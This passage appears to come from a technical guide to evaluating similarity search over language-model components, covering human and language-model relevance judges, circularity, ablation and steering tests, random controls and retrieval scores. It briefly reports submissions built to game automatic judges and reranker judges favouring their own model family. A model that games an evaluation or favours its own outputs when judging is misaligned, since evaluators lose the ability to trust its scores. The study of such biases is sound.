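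We can estimate that risk from the 200-pair example, in which B accepted 60% of the pairs A called related and about 7% of those A called unrelated. Suppose two measures each return ten candidates for each of 50 queries and share four of the ten on average. The shared candidates add the same amount to both scores, so only the other 300 from each measure affect the comparison. If A calls 150 of the first measure's 300 related and 125 of the second's, the first measure leads by 25 out of 500, or 5 percentage points.

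Under B's grades we would expect about 100 and 87, so the lead shrinks to roughly 13. If the disagreements are independent, the standard deviation of that lead is about 9, and the order reverses about 8% of the time. With a lead of 2 percentage points under A's grades, the order reverses more than a quarter of the time. So when results are averaged over fifty queries, a moderate lead usually holds if the assessor changes, but a small one could easily depend on who did the grading.

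Real disagreements are probably less convenient than this. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* found that a second TREC-4 assessor almost always confirmed a relevant judgment when many systems had ranked the document high, but overturned it about half the time when they had ranked it low. Candidates that only one similarity measure returned may resemble those low-ranked documents, and they decide which measure scores better. If the evaluator can have only some pairs graded twice, the pairs with these candidates should come first.

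A habit shared by assessors is a bigger threat than random disagreement because its effect doesn't average out. Webber notes that stable rankings are unsurprising if assessors' differences are unrelated to the differences between systems, but warns about assessors who just look for keywords. Here, an assessor might similarly glance at the promoted tokens and skip the passages. If this raises the acceptance rate for one measure's 300 candidates by 5 percentage points, that measure gains 15 more candidates judged related, which exceeds the expected lead of 13. A high kappa wouldn't rule this out, because two assessors with the same habit would make the same mistakes.

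The evaluator can check for random disagreement by adapting Voorhees's method. A program picks A's or B's grades at random for each of the 50 queries, calculates the four scores, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the top two measures change places in 300 of the 1,000 runs, the evaluator should report them as tied. Every run uses the same 50 queries, so this doesn't show how the order would change with different ones. For that problem, Urbano and Marrero (2017), in *Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation between the Test Collection Results*, estimate how closely a ranking from a limited set of queries matches the true one.

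## Language models as assessors

Eight people can grade 2,350 pairs from fifty queries twice in about 20 hours each. Larger collections soon become impractical to grade by hand. Comparing similarity measures layer by layer in Gemma-2-2B, for example, might take 100 queries in each of the 26 layers. With 40 candidates per query, that makes 104,000 pairs. At two minutes a pair, one assessor would need nearly 3,500 hours, or about two years of full-time work. A language model can grade a pair almost instantly and at much lower cost.

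*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reports that Microsoft has used language models to judge relevance for Bing since late 2022, alongside expert human labellers and with regular checks against trained assessors. UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of Bing's method, prompts a model such as GPT-4o to grade a passage's relevance to a query from 0 to 3.

### Single grades and system rankings

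In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) compared UMBRELA's grades with those of human assessors in five TREC collections. With grades reduced to relevant or not relevant, Cohen's kappa was between 0.42 and 0.50, about the same as Voorhees found between two human assessors. Yet the search systems ranked in nearly the same order whether they were scored with UMBRELA's grades or the humans'. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.85 to 0.95 when the systems were scored by average precision, and 0.77 to 0.87 when the score depended only on the position of the first relevant result.

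A short calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a judge accepts a share $t$ of the pairs that people call related and a share $f$ of those they call unrelated. If a share $p$ of a measure's top ten is really related, the judge will on average accept

$$a = tp + f(1-p) = f + (t-f)\,p.$$

If $t$ is larger than $f$ and both are the same for every measure, a higher $p$ always gives a higher $a$, even if many individual grades are wrong. With $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.30$, two measures with true shares of 0.60 and 0.50 score 0.69 and 0.625. The order is correct, but the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6.5, so chance can reverse the order more easily.

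This matters most among the best systems, whose scores are close together. Balog and colleagues found that model judges often missed differences that were small but statistically significant under human grades. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) cites experiments in which tau fell to about 0.51 when only the 20 best systems were compared. The scores of four reasonable similarity measures could be just as close.

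Agreement between models and human assessors also depends on the score. For *NormasTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) had four experts grade 812 pairs of queries and Brazilian legal documents, then gave the same pairs to three models with two prompts each. Weighted kappa between models and experts was 0.32 to 0.53. The experts agreed more with each other. Their kappa was 0.73 for the two who agreed most and 0.55 for another pair of experts who agreed less. When the researchers ranked 15 search systems by nDCG@10, tau between the model and human rankings was often above 0.90. Agreement was less reliable for precision, the share of the top ten results that are relevant, which is also the simplest score for a list of similar components. Eight of the 15 systems were variants of BM25, so the high tau values come from a fairly narrow comparison.

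### Inflated grades

Model judges often give higher grades than people do. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on two TREC collections. On a two-grade scale, the models overrated 19% to 45% of passages. On a four-grade scale, they overrated 45% to 67% and underrated only 5% to 12%. They rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top grade, but often gave it a 1 or a 2. On the 0–3 scale for components, this kind of error would mean that many pairs sharing only a broad theme are graded "related".

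The models' confidence did not help identify their errors. In the two-grade task, every model assigned its answers an average probability above 95%, both when they were right and when they were wrong. An evaluator therefore can't rely on low confidence to choose which pairs a person should check.

Some of the inflation came from matching words. When Yu and colleagues put the query at the start of an irrelevant passage, Gemma-3-4B gave most such passages the top grade, though Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B were fairly robust. A judge with this weakness might rate two latents as related because "bank" appears throughout both sets of passages, even if one latent fires on river banks and the other on banks that lend money.

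Some language models accept too many irrelevant documents and others reject too many relevant ones, so evaluators need to measure the direction of the bias for each judge. Saha and colleagues tested models on Wikipedia articles in which people had highlighted the relevant text. Llama-3.1-8B accepted about 70% of the irrelevant articles that search systems had ranked highly. GPT-4.1-mini made far fewer errors of this kind, but rejected 39% of the relevant articles in one collection and 28% in the other.

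The models also had to copy out the relevant parts of relevant articles. On average, only 53% to 62% of what GPT-4.1-mini copied was text that people had highlighted, depending on the collection and the examples in the prompt. A model can therefore grade an article correctly while basing the grade partly on text that people didn't consider relevant.

Most of the models in these studies are small, and stronger ones may well agree better with people. But a stronger judge does not solve the problem of the judge and the system under test making the same mistakes.

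### When the judge also does the ranking

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this problem, called circularity, with the 60 best retrieval systems from a 2024 TREC evaluation. UMBRELA and the human assessors first scored the systems as submitted, and disagreed about which system was better in about 8% of pairs (a tau of 0.84).

The researchers then reordered each system's results by UMBRELA's grades, breaking ties by the original order. The results also scored better with human assessors, so the improvement was real. But on the reordered results, UMBRELA's grades ranked 18% of system pairs in the opposite order from human grades. Tau fell to 0.63, and to 0.44 among the top 20. Twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95 under UMBRELA's grades, which would leave almost no room for improvement, but only 0.68 to 0.72 under human grades.

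The high scores are expected, because nDCG rewards ordering documents by grade and these systems had sorted theirs by the same grades. If UMBRELA graded a document too high, the error moved the document up the list, and the evaluation then counted that higher position as correct.

Submissions can also be designed to do well with an automatic judge. Balog and colleagues describe one that ranked 5th under automatic evaluation and 28th under human evaluation.

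Meng and colleagues looked for similar favouritism in rerankers, models that reorder a search engine's initial results. They used eight rerankers from three families as judges and had each score all eight and plain BM25. Each judge tended to put its own reranker first and others of the same family next. For example, the 7-billion-parameter RankLLaMA ranked itself first and the 13-billion-parameter version second, while the larger model did the reverse.

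The bias also extended across model families. Judges from the monoT5 and RankLLaMA families rated each other's rerankers well above those from Rank1, a family whose models generate reasoning before answering. They sometimes scored Rank1 close to plain BM25, although it was clearly better based on human judgments. With those judgments, average precision on the 2019 collection was 0.402 for the smallest Rank1 model and 0.248 for BM25. Choosing a judge from another family therefore reduces the risk of bias but does not remove it.

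A good kappa with human assessors does not rule out a judge's bias towards its own model family. The smallest Rank1 judge had a kappa of 0.38 to 0.48, not far below UMBRELA's, and the Rank1 judges still favoured Rank1 models.

### How circularity arises for components

Suppose a tool ranks latents by the similarity of their machine-written explanations, and the judge reads the same explanations. One latent fires on "plant" only when it means a factory, but its explanation reads "plants and plant-related topics". The tool ranks this latent near the top for a query latent about gardening because both explanations mention plants, and the judge gives it a high grade for the same reason. Someone who read the passages on which the two latents fire would see that one fires on gardens and the other on factories.

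The opposite error also favours the tool. Balcells and colleagues found two correlated latents with unrelated explanations. Activation similarity would return this pair, but the judge would probably mark it as a mistake, so the tool would not be penalised for missing it.

The judge's $f$ in the earlier formula now differs between measures. Suppose 60% of the results from activation similarity are really related, and 50% of those from the explanation search. The judge accepts 30% of the unrelated results from the first but 45% from the second, because misleading explanations put many of them on the list. With $t = 0.95$ for both, the explanation search scores 0.70 and activation similarity scores 0.69, so the worse measure ranks higher. Grading more queries would only make this wrong result look more certain.

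Replacing the explanations with passages removes the most direct source of this error. A weaker version remains if the judge belongs to the same model family as the explainer. For example, GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanation for latent 1661 on Neuronpedia. If that model misreads the passages that activate a latent most strongly, a judge from the same family may misread them in the same way.

### Published model ratings of latents

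Language models have judged pairs of latents in at least two studies. The earlier one, *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024), introduced SAE Match, which pairs latents in different layers by the difference between their weights. GPT-4o mini compared the Neuronpedia descriptions of matched latents in Gemma 2 and rated each pair 1 for different meanings, 2 for possibly similar meanings or 3 for the same meaning. Each experiment used about 1,600 ratings.

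Almost no pairs in the early layers were rated the same, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. But matched latents in the early layers sometimes fired together. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that early latents may respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. They also found that the early SAEs differed widely in how many latents fire at once, which seems to have made the matches worse. A low rating could therefore come from a bad match or a bad description, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which.

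The prompt also set a lenient standard for scoring. Its example of a pair that should score 3 matched "words related to data labeling and classification" with a description of labels or identifiers in a structured format. Two latents with these descriptions might score only 1 under the relevance criterion for triggers.

Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the similarity of two latents' explanations on a finer scale, from 1 to 10. They trained two SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 8 of Pythia-160M from different random seeds, matched the latents one to one by decoder cosine, and sorted the pairs into five bands by cosine. Each band's average rating covers 20 pairs.

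| Decoder cosine | Matched pairs in the band | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

GPT-4.1 received only the two explanations. It had written each one from the ten passages on which the latent fired most strongly, so neither step used weaker activations or the latents' effects on the output. Suvorikova and colleagues treat agreement between explanations as a separate kind of similarity, which can conflict with the other kinds.

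Decoder cosine does not use explanations, so the study avoids the circularity of the explanation search. The rise from 1.71 to 8.28 is therefore evidence that latents with closer decoder directions tend to have more similar explanations. It is weaker evidence that they have the same function, because GPT-4.1 could have made the same mistake in both explanations, and a rating of 8 would then reflect that mistake.

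Ratings also vary a lot within a band. One pair with a cosine below 0.58 got a 9 because both explanations were about the word "yellow". If ratings within a band have a standard deviation of 2, each average has a standard error of about 0.45, so the step from 3.27 to 4.12 could be chance, but the jump to 8.28 is too large for that. The top band is very wide, however, so its average doesn't show whether a cosine of 0.6 is nearly as good as one of 0.95.

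These one-to-one pairs also differ from search results, since 83% of them fell in the top band. A search within one SAE returns ten or more neighbours per query, and most may have much lower cosines. To test such a list, the judge has to grade the neighbours themselves.

### Testing a judge before using it

The fifty queries that people have already graded can serve as the anchor set for comparing the judge's grades with human grades. The evaluator uses ten of the queries to write the prompt and the other forty to test the judge. If the judge passes, it can grade new queries.

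People must grade the items before they see the model's grades. Dietz and colleagues warn that people who see a model's answer tend to go along with it, even when it is wrong. Fernandes and colleagues describe a legal collection in which an expert reviewed the model's grades and agreed with all of them. The collection's creators noted the risk of confirmation bias.

The judge should come from a model family that did not write the explanations and plays no part in any measure under test. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family for judging, or taking a majority vote among several models and leaving out any related to the system under test. The evaluator should also record the judge's exact version, because companies change and retire models.

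The judge then gets the same raw evidence as a human assessor, with no explanations, similarity scores or ranks. The two grades need separate prompts, so that the evidence for one cannot influence the other. The judge should see the same number of passages for both components, all of the same length, because Yu and colleagues found that models gave lower grades to shortened passages even when the meaning was unchanged.

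Each pair also needs its own prompt. Balog and colleagues cite work in which the relevance of earlier documents in a batch affected a model's grades for later ones. The evaluator can present each pair twice, once in each order, because the grade should not depend on which component comes first. When Yu and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two passages, 24% to 45% of the choices changed with the order.

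Asking the judge to quote the passages behind its grade is useful because a person can then check some of them. It probably won't make the grades more accurate. In Fernandes and colleagues' study, asking for a reason before the grade changed the average error by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2.

The planted duplicates and random pairs from the human pool also test the judge. The evaluator should set the thresholds before seeing the judge's results. The values below are only reasonable starting points.

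| Check | Reject the judge if |
|---|---|
| Planted duplicates | It recognises clearly fewer than the human assessors do |
| Random pairs | It calls more than 5% related when people call almost none related |
| Swapped pairs | More than 10% change between related and unrelated |
| Anchor set, all pairs | Its weighted kappa with people is more than 0.1 below the kappa between people |
| Anchor set, by measure | It inflates one measure's score more than another's by at least half the lead it reports |

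The kappa rule is strict. If the kappa between people were 0.73, as for the closest pair of experts in *NormasTCU*, all six combinations of model and prompt would fail, although they often ranked the search systems well. An evaluator who only wants to separate good measures from bad ones could relax this rule, but not the last one, the check for circularity. For that check, the evaluator subtracts the share of each measure's candidates that people accept from the share that the judge accepts. If the difference is 10 points for every measure, the judge probably puts the measures in the same order as people would. A difference of 20 points for the explanation search and 5 for activation similarity would mean that the judge favours the explanation search.

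Even forty queries give only a rough estimate. Suppose the judge and the human assessors disagree on a fifth of pairs, and two measures share four of their ten candidates. The standard error of the difference in inflation is then about 2.4 percentage points, so a bias of up to about 5 points could easily go unnoticed. If the judge's labels put one measure 3 points ahead on a thousand new queries, the evaluator still can't be sure which measure is better.

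With enough human grades, it is possible to correct for the bias. The evaluator estimates $t$ and $f$ separately for each measure and solves the earlier formula for the true share:

$$p = \frac{a-f}{t-f}.$$

For the explanation search, this gives the correct value, $(0.70 - 0.45)/(0.95 - 0.45) = 0.50$. But an error of 0.05 in $f$ would change the result by about 5 points, so the correction also needs a large anchor set when two measures are close.

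If the judge fails, the evaluator can change the prompt or the model and test again, but only on human-graded queries that weren't used to make the change. Otherwise the new prompt may be overfitted to the earlier queries.

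## Testing relatedness by intervention

Human and model assessors grade pairs from dashboards, so a high effect grade is only a prediction about what two components do in the model. An evaluator can test the prediction by ablating or steering both components and comparing how the output changes. The same tests supply the yes-or-no labels for backup and feeding relations.

### Ablating and steering a pair

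The evaluator collects about 100 passages for each query component, leaving out any text that appeared on the dashboards or that the similarity measures used. For latents, some of the passages should make both the query and the candidate fire. The evaluator then runs the model on every passage four times: unchanged, without the query component, without the candidate, and without both.

Let $\Delta_q$, $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_{qc}$ be the average fall in the correct token's logit after ablating the query component, the candidate, and both, respectively. The difference $\Delta_{qc} - \Delta_q$ is the effect of ablating the candidate when the query component is already ablated. The invented numbers below show how this difference helps distinguish relations.

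| Relation of the candidate to the query component | $\Delta_q$ | $\Delta_c$ | $\Delta_{qc}$ | $\Delta_{qc} - \Delta_q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alongside it | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Backs it up | 0.3 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Acts only by feeding it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Suppresses what it promotes | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Ablating the backup affects the logit only if the query component has also been ablated. The feeding component has an effect only while the query component is intact. Ablating the suppressor raises the logit, but by less when there is less to suppress.

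Two unrelated components can also produce the numbers in the first row, because both may help to predict the same word for different reasons. The evaluator therefore has to compare the changes across all the logits, as the causal similarity formula does, and check whether they are similar in size. Accuracy is a poor substitute for logits because it changes only when the model's top prediction changes. Two small, independent effects can therefore look like a backup relation if together they are just large enough to change the answer.

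For the steering test, the evaluator adds each latent's decoder direction to passages where neither latent fires, at a strength the latents reach in ordinary text, and compares the resulting logit changes. For heads, the evaluator can double each head's output instead. Latents with nearly the same decoder direction pass this test automatically, so passing doesn't show whether the same inputs trigger them.

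The same method works for larger groups, but the number of ablations grows quickly. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes an experiment that ablates every non-empty subset of five attention heads, which takes 31 ablations. Ten heads would take 1,023. The 1,300 pairs in the earlier pool example, with 100 passages each, require about 270,000 ablation runs, and steering adds about half that number.

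### Random components as controls

Ablating almost any active component changes the output a little, so the evaluator repeats the tests with random components in the candidate's place to find out whether its result is unusual. These components should come from the candidate's layer and have a similar activation size. If the test ablates a group, the control group needs the same number of components in each layer.

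The layer matters because the same kind of component can have very different effects at different depths. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied latents that fire on one word and its variants. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating these latents lowered the word's logit 13 to 30 times as much in the last quarter of the layers as in the first. A late-layer control would therefore make most early candidates look unimportant.

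As controls, Cho and colleagues drew random latents from the same SAE with an average activation, when active, within a factor of two of the tested latent's. The single-word latents did significantly more damage than the controls in 178 of 208 layers. They averaged each latent's effect over the tokens where it fired. Pair tests need the same precaution, because a control that never fires on the test passages has no effect, and almost any candidate would have a larger one.

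*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) shows how ablation results can mislead without a control. The study took a model trained on gene activity in single cells and ranked 324 of its attention heads by how well they matched known regulatory links between genes. Ablating the top 50 heads barely changed the model's score, from 0.704 to 0.701, while ablating only 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop. The ranking had apparently picked heads that mattered less than average. Without the random ablation, the first result might have suggested that the task doesn't depend on attention heads.

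Controls can also show that an effect is smaller than it looks. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, silenced nine neurons that seemed to signal false answers in the model Gemma 3 4B. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing nine random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop would probably have happened with any nine neurons from those layers.

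Random neurons may still be too easy to beat as controls. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected for three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the selection. Cavus and colleagues suggest drawing controls from these close correlates, but did not run that test. The test would suit similarity search well, because a user wants to know whether the candidate is a better answer than other components that fire on much the same text.

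The number of controls matters too. An unrelated candidate has a 1 in 21 chance of beating all of 20 random components used as controls, so about 62 of 1,300 unrelated candidates would pass. With 199 controls, six or seven would. To save computation, candidates for the same query can share controls if they are in the same layer and have similar activation sizes.

A group of attention heads may leave too few other heads in a layer for a matched control. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer, so if a group includes seven heads from one layer, only five remain to compare them with. Ablating a large group also reveals little about individual pairs. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) used weights to sort heads into communities. One community contained all five known induction heads and two of the three name movers, and ablating it removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from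 earlier text. The induction heads alone could account for most of that loss, so the result doesn't show that the name movers do the same job.

### Relations that ablation hides

Two components can be closely related even if ablating either one changes almost nothing. Other components may already carry the same information (redundancy), or later components may compensate for the ablation (self-repair).

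McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023, *The Hydra Effect*) found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. They detected this by measuring each layer's direct contribution to the output before and after the ablation. They also found that late MLP layers normally reduce the logit of the most likely token. If those layers reduce it less after an ablation, the logit partly recovers without any backup component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the work to single heads and to text from the whole pretraining distribution. Self-repair appeared in many later layers, but the amount varied between heads, so an evaluator can't correct for it by multiplying every ablation effect by the same number.

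The amount of redundancy can also depend on the SAE. After ablating a single-word latent, Cho and colleagues read a prediction directly from the residual stream at the same layer and checked the rank of the latent's word. The word stayed within about twice its original rank for 96–98% of latents in LlamaScope, a set of SAEs for Llama models, but for only 62–71% in Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2. An ablation test could therefore find fewer related pairs in LlamaScope even if the search worked equally well on both. The models also differ, so the SAEs may not explain the whole gap.

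Steering can reveal effects that ablation misses. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for directions in Gemma 2 that produce three kinds of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Adding eight directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for flattery and 86% for harmony-seeking, though only 40% for avoiding conflict. To test whether the model needed the directions, they removed them from sycophantic runs and calculated

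$$\text{necessity} = \frac{K_{\text{ablate}} - K_{\text{random}}}{K_{\text{full}} - K_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $K$ measures how far the next-token probabilities moved after removing the chosen directions, the same number of random directions, or the layer's whole activation. A score of 0 means no more effect than random directions, and 1 means as much as zeroing the layer. At layer 22, the highest of the three scores was 0.063. An evaluator who relied on ablation alone would have concluded that these directions hardly matter.

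Ablating pairs finds only some hidden relations. Suppose any one of three heads is enough to supply the right answer. Performance drops only when all three are ablated, so an evaluator using the pair test would label all three pairs unrelated. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a pruning experiment with a practical way around this. The researchers removed the least important head, measured all the remaining heads again, and repeated. An evaluator could likewise ablate the query component and its strongest known backup, then measure the other candidates again. If none of these tests shows an effect, the label should be "not detected" rather than "unrelated".

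### Matched latents that never fire

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Mohamed Bal used a toy model with known features to measure how often a latent with the right decoder direction fails to fire. The model compresses 32 artificial features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained two SAEs with 128 latents each on the model's activations. One used at most four latents per input and recovered the features well, while the other was deliberately poor and used up to thirteen.

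Bal matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the closest decoder direction, ignoring the sign of the cosine. Bal then presented each feature alone, ablated its latent and measured the output. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents were causally inert, meaning they never fired in 500 samples containing their feature. In the good SAE, 2 of the 22 were inert.

The abstract describes the 17 as latents that passed the usual cosine threshold of 0.90. But the detailed results count all 22 matches, close or not, and mention only one of the 17 as having passed, with a cosine of 0.92. The 77% figure is therefore a failure rate for all the matches, not for the close ones alone.

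A second run, with stricter settings to make the results repeatable, gives a better estimate. In the poor SAE, 18 of the 22 features passed the threshold, and 3 of those 18 latents were inert (17%). In the good SAE, all 22 passed and 2 were inert (9%). These counts are too small to show that the two SAEs differ. All five inert latents had a cosine of at least 0.986, so a higher threshold would not have removed them.

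All five came from pairs of features that point in opposite directions. For example, features 1 and 8 of the toy model lie on the same axis, and the good SAE learned one latent for both. The latent fired on every sample with feature 1 but never on samples with feature 8, since SAE activations can't be negative. Its cosine with both features was almost exactly 1 only because the matching ignored the sign.

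The same latent was very effective for steering. When Bal added it with a negative sign, the output for feature 8 changed 310 times as much as the other outputs did on average. For the five opposite pairs, this ratio was between 143 and 310, although ablation had no effect. An evaluator would therefore have judged these latents excellent matches using only steering, but useless using only ablation.

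Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 Small with 83 concepts, such as astronomy and beekeeping. Bal estimated each concept's direction as the difference between the average activations on eight prompts about the concept and eight prompts that were not. This estimate is rough, so Bal lowered the cosine threshold to 0.5. Only seven matches passed, and one of those latents never fired on its concept. With seven cases, the true share of matched latents that never fire on their concept could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%.

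A few decoder directions kept appearing as the nearest match, which is a more useful result for similarity search. One latent was the nearest match for 8 of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Two others matched five concepts each and another matched four, so these four hubs accounted for 22 of the 83 nearest matches. The same latents recurred with two smaller sets of concepts. They might respond to something that many of the prompts share, and prompts written from a template produced more repeats. The latents might also respond to several unrelated things.

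Hubs, which are components that appear in many result lists, are easy to look for. Fifty queries with ten results each give 500 result slots, so a latent in an SAE with 16,384 latents appears about 0.03 times on average. If one latent appears in ten lists, the evaluator can test it against queries that did not return it. If it does equally well on those, its appearance in the ten lists is weak evidence that it is specifically related to those ten queries.

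Before running any ablations, the evaluator can also check whether each candidate fires on the query's passages. This takes very little computation because the later layers don't need to run. A candidate that doesn't fire doesn't share the query's trigger on that text, but it may still have the same effect elsewhere, as in the earlier example of one latent split into four.

### A component search tested with interventions

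*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) combines a component search with causal tests. The system creates a structured record for each component, called a Manifestation Unit. Each record includes the component's name, the concepts it responds to, correlated components and instructions for interventions. Users search the records with questions such as "Which dimensions relate to smiling?" The researchers built the system for an image generator with 512 dimensions, an image classifier with 224 filters (units that detect a visual pattern anywhere in a picture) and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small.

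On 50 questions per image model, precision in the top five was 89.6% for the generator and 96.8% for the classifier. A standard search that combined word matching with text embeddings scored 18.0% and 20.4% on the same statistics. When the researchers rewrote the statistics as ordinary prose, precision fell to 3.7% and 2.8%.

The problem is that a program built the gold sets (the lists of correct answers) from the same records that the system searched. For a question about smiling, the correct answers were the components whose records listed smiling among their strongest associations. If someone had filled the records with random associations, a search that read them perfectly would still have scored 100%.

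Chouman and colleagues reply that the standard search had access to the same statistics and did much worse, so the advantage must come from the structure of the records. This is a reasonable defence of their claim about structure, but it doesn't show that the records describe the components accurately, or that two components in the same list have related functions.

The precision figures also seem to be based on documents rather than components. Twenty of the 50 questions name a component and have only one correct record each, so if precision were calculated over components, it could not exceed 20% in the top five on those questions. But the classifier's records are split into up to five documents per filter, and counting several documents about the same filter as correct would explain the high scores.

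The interventions on the classifier are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the gold sets. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs of an original and a target class. For each pair, the system retrieved eight filters linked to the target class, and the researchers multiplied those filters' activations by 30, 50 or 70. In 76.3% of the 270 trials, the classifier switched its prediction to the target class, whose probability rose by more than 0.1. With random filters, this happened in 6.7% of trials.

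Most of the difference came from choosing filters that respond selectively to the target class. This worked in 58.9% of trials without the system's extra rule, which accepts a filter only if it responds most strongly to the target class. One filter, for example, responded mainly to dogs and more weakly to cats, so amplifying it to get "cat" could make "dog" more likely instead.

Multiplying activations by 30 or more takes the classifier far from normal operation, but an ablation test on ordinary images gave a similar result. Setting the eight filters for a class to zero reduced accuracy on correctly classified images from 100% to 61.7%, while doing the same to eight random filters reduced it only to 96.4%. The random filters were not matched to the retrieved ones by layer. If the retrieved filters were mostly in the last layer, where changes affect the class scores more directly, part of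 the gap would be due to the layer. The tests also changed all eight filters together, so they don't show that each one contributes.

The results for GPT-2 Small are weaker. According to Chouman and colleagues, the system found five of seven known name mover heads (a recall of 0.71) in its top 30 results, while a random 30 of the 144 heads would contain about 1.5. But their average recall over eight wordings of the question was 0.41, or about three heads, compared with 0.30, or about two heads, for their own random searches.

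All seven heads are in layers 7 to 9, which contain only 36 heads in total. Thirty heads chosen at random from those layers would include 5.8 of the seven on average. A search could therefore find five just by returning heads mostly from these layers, and a control matched for layer would have revealed this.

It's also doubtful that all seven are name movers, since only two of the name movers described earlier, 9.6 and 9.9, are in these layers. Of the known heads listed in the appendix, exactly seven are in layers 7 to 9: the two name movers, four S-inhibition heads and an induction head. If those are the seven, the test measures how well the search finds parts of the same circuit, and belonging to the same circuit is a looser relation than having the same function.

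Chouman and colleagues then measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each set of heads could restore after a change to the prompt. Thirty retrieved heads restored 40.9%, compared with 23.3% for 30 random heads. Seven retrieved heads restored 3.7%, less than the roughly 5% for random heads and the 11.7% for the seven known heads. None of the record fields selected heads with significantly more causal effect than random ones. The researchers report this and claim only that the system finds known heads, not that every head it finds has a causal role.

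### Labels that favour causal measures

A gold set favours a search method that reads the same records the set was built from. Labels from interventions can likewise favour causal similarity. For example, an evaluator might call two components related if ablating each one has similar effects on 100 passages. If causal similarity uses the same ablations on the same passages, it reproduces every label, including the wrong ones.

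Using different passages removes most of the errors that come from chance. Suppose unrelated pairs have a true similarity of 0, but each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the evaluator labels pairs above 0.15 as related. Out of 1,000 unrelated pairs, about 67 get the wrong label. Causal similarity repeats all 67 errors if it is measured on the same passages, but would put only four or five of those pairs above 0.15 on independent ones. Taking the new passages from a different kind of text is better still, because two samples of news articles may share the same oddities.

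New passages don't correct errors caused by the intervention itself. Setting a head's output to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and two heads may look alike only because the model reacts to both ablations in the same unusual way. If causal similarity uses zero ablation, the labels could come from replacing each head's output with its output on another passage. For latents, steering is a less neutral source of labels because it favours decoder cosine.

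Another remedy is to change the output that the evaluator measures. Instead of comparing next-token logits, the labels could depend on whether the model still answers a question correctly, or on how later layers change. The choice affects which layers do well. Cho and colleagues found that ablating early latents disrupted the following layers 4 to 16 times as much as ablating late ones, although late latents had more effect on the final logits. Labels based only on the final logits would therefore miss many relations between early latents.

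Causal similarity will probably keep some advantage, since all these labels are based on similar effects. The evaluator should also score every measure against the human grades. If causal similarity leads by 10 points on labels from its own type of ablation but by only 1 point on labels from another intervention and on the human effect grades, most of the 10-point lead probably comes from how the evaluator made the labels.

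## Scoring the rankings and comparing measures

Whether the labels come from people or from ablations, the evaluator must score each ranked list, average the scores over the queries and decide whether one measure is really better than another. Information retrieval has several standard scores, and the right one depends on what the search is for.

### Scoring one list

Suppose any grade above 0 counts as related, and the pool contains four related candidates for a query, with grades of 3, 2, 2 and 1. If a measure's top five candidates have grades of 3, 0, 2, 1 and 0, the top five leave out one of the two candidates with a grade of 2.

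Precision at $k$ is the share of the top $k$ that is related, which is $3/5 = 0.60$. Recall at $k$ is the share of all related candidates that appear in the top $k$, which is $3/4 = 0.75$. Average precision (AP) takes the precision at the rank of each related candidate, adds these values up and divides by the total number of related candidates, $R$:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\ \text{related}} P@i = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{2}{3}+\frac{3}{4}\right) \approx 0.60.$$

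The missed candidate adds nothing to the sum but still counts in $R$.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) also uses the grades. It divides each grade $g_i$ by a discount that grows with rank, adds up the results, and compares the total with that of the best possible order:

$$\mathrm{DCG}@k = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \mathrm{nDCG}@5 = \frac{3+0+1+0.43+0}{3+1.26+1+0.43+0} \approx 0.78.$$

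Swapping the first two candidates shows how the scores differ.

| Score | Grades 3, 0, 2, 1, 0 | Grades 0, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Recall at 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average precision | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| nDCG@5 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

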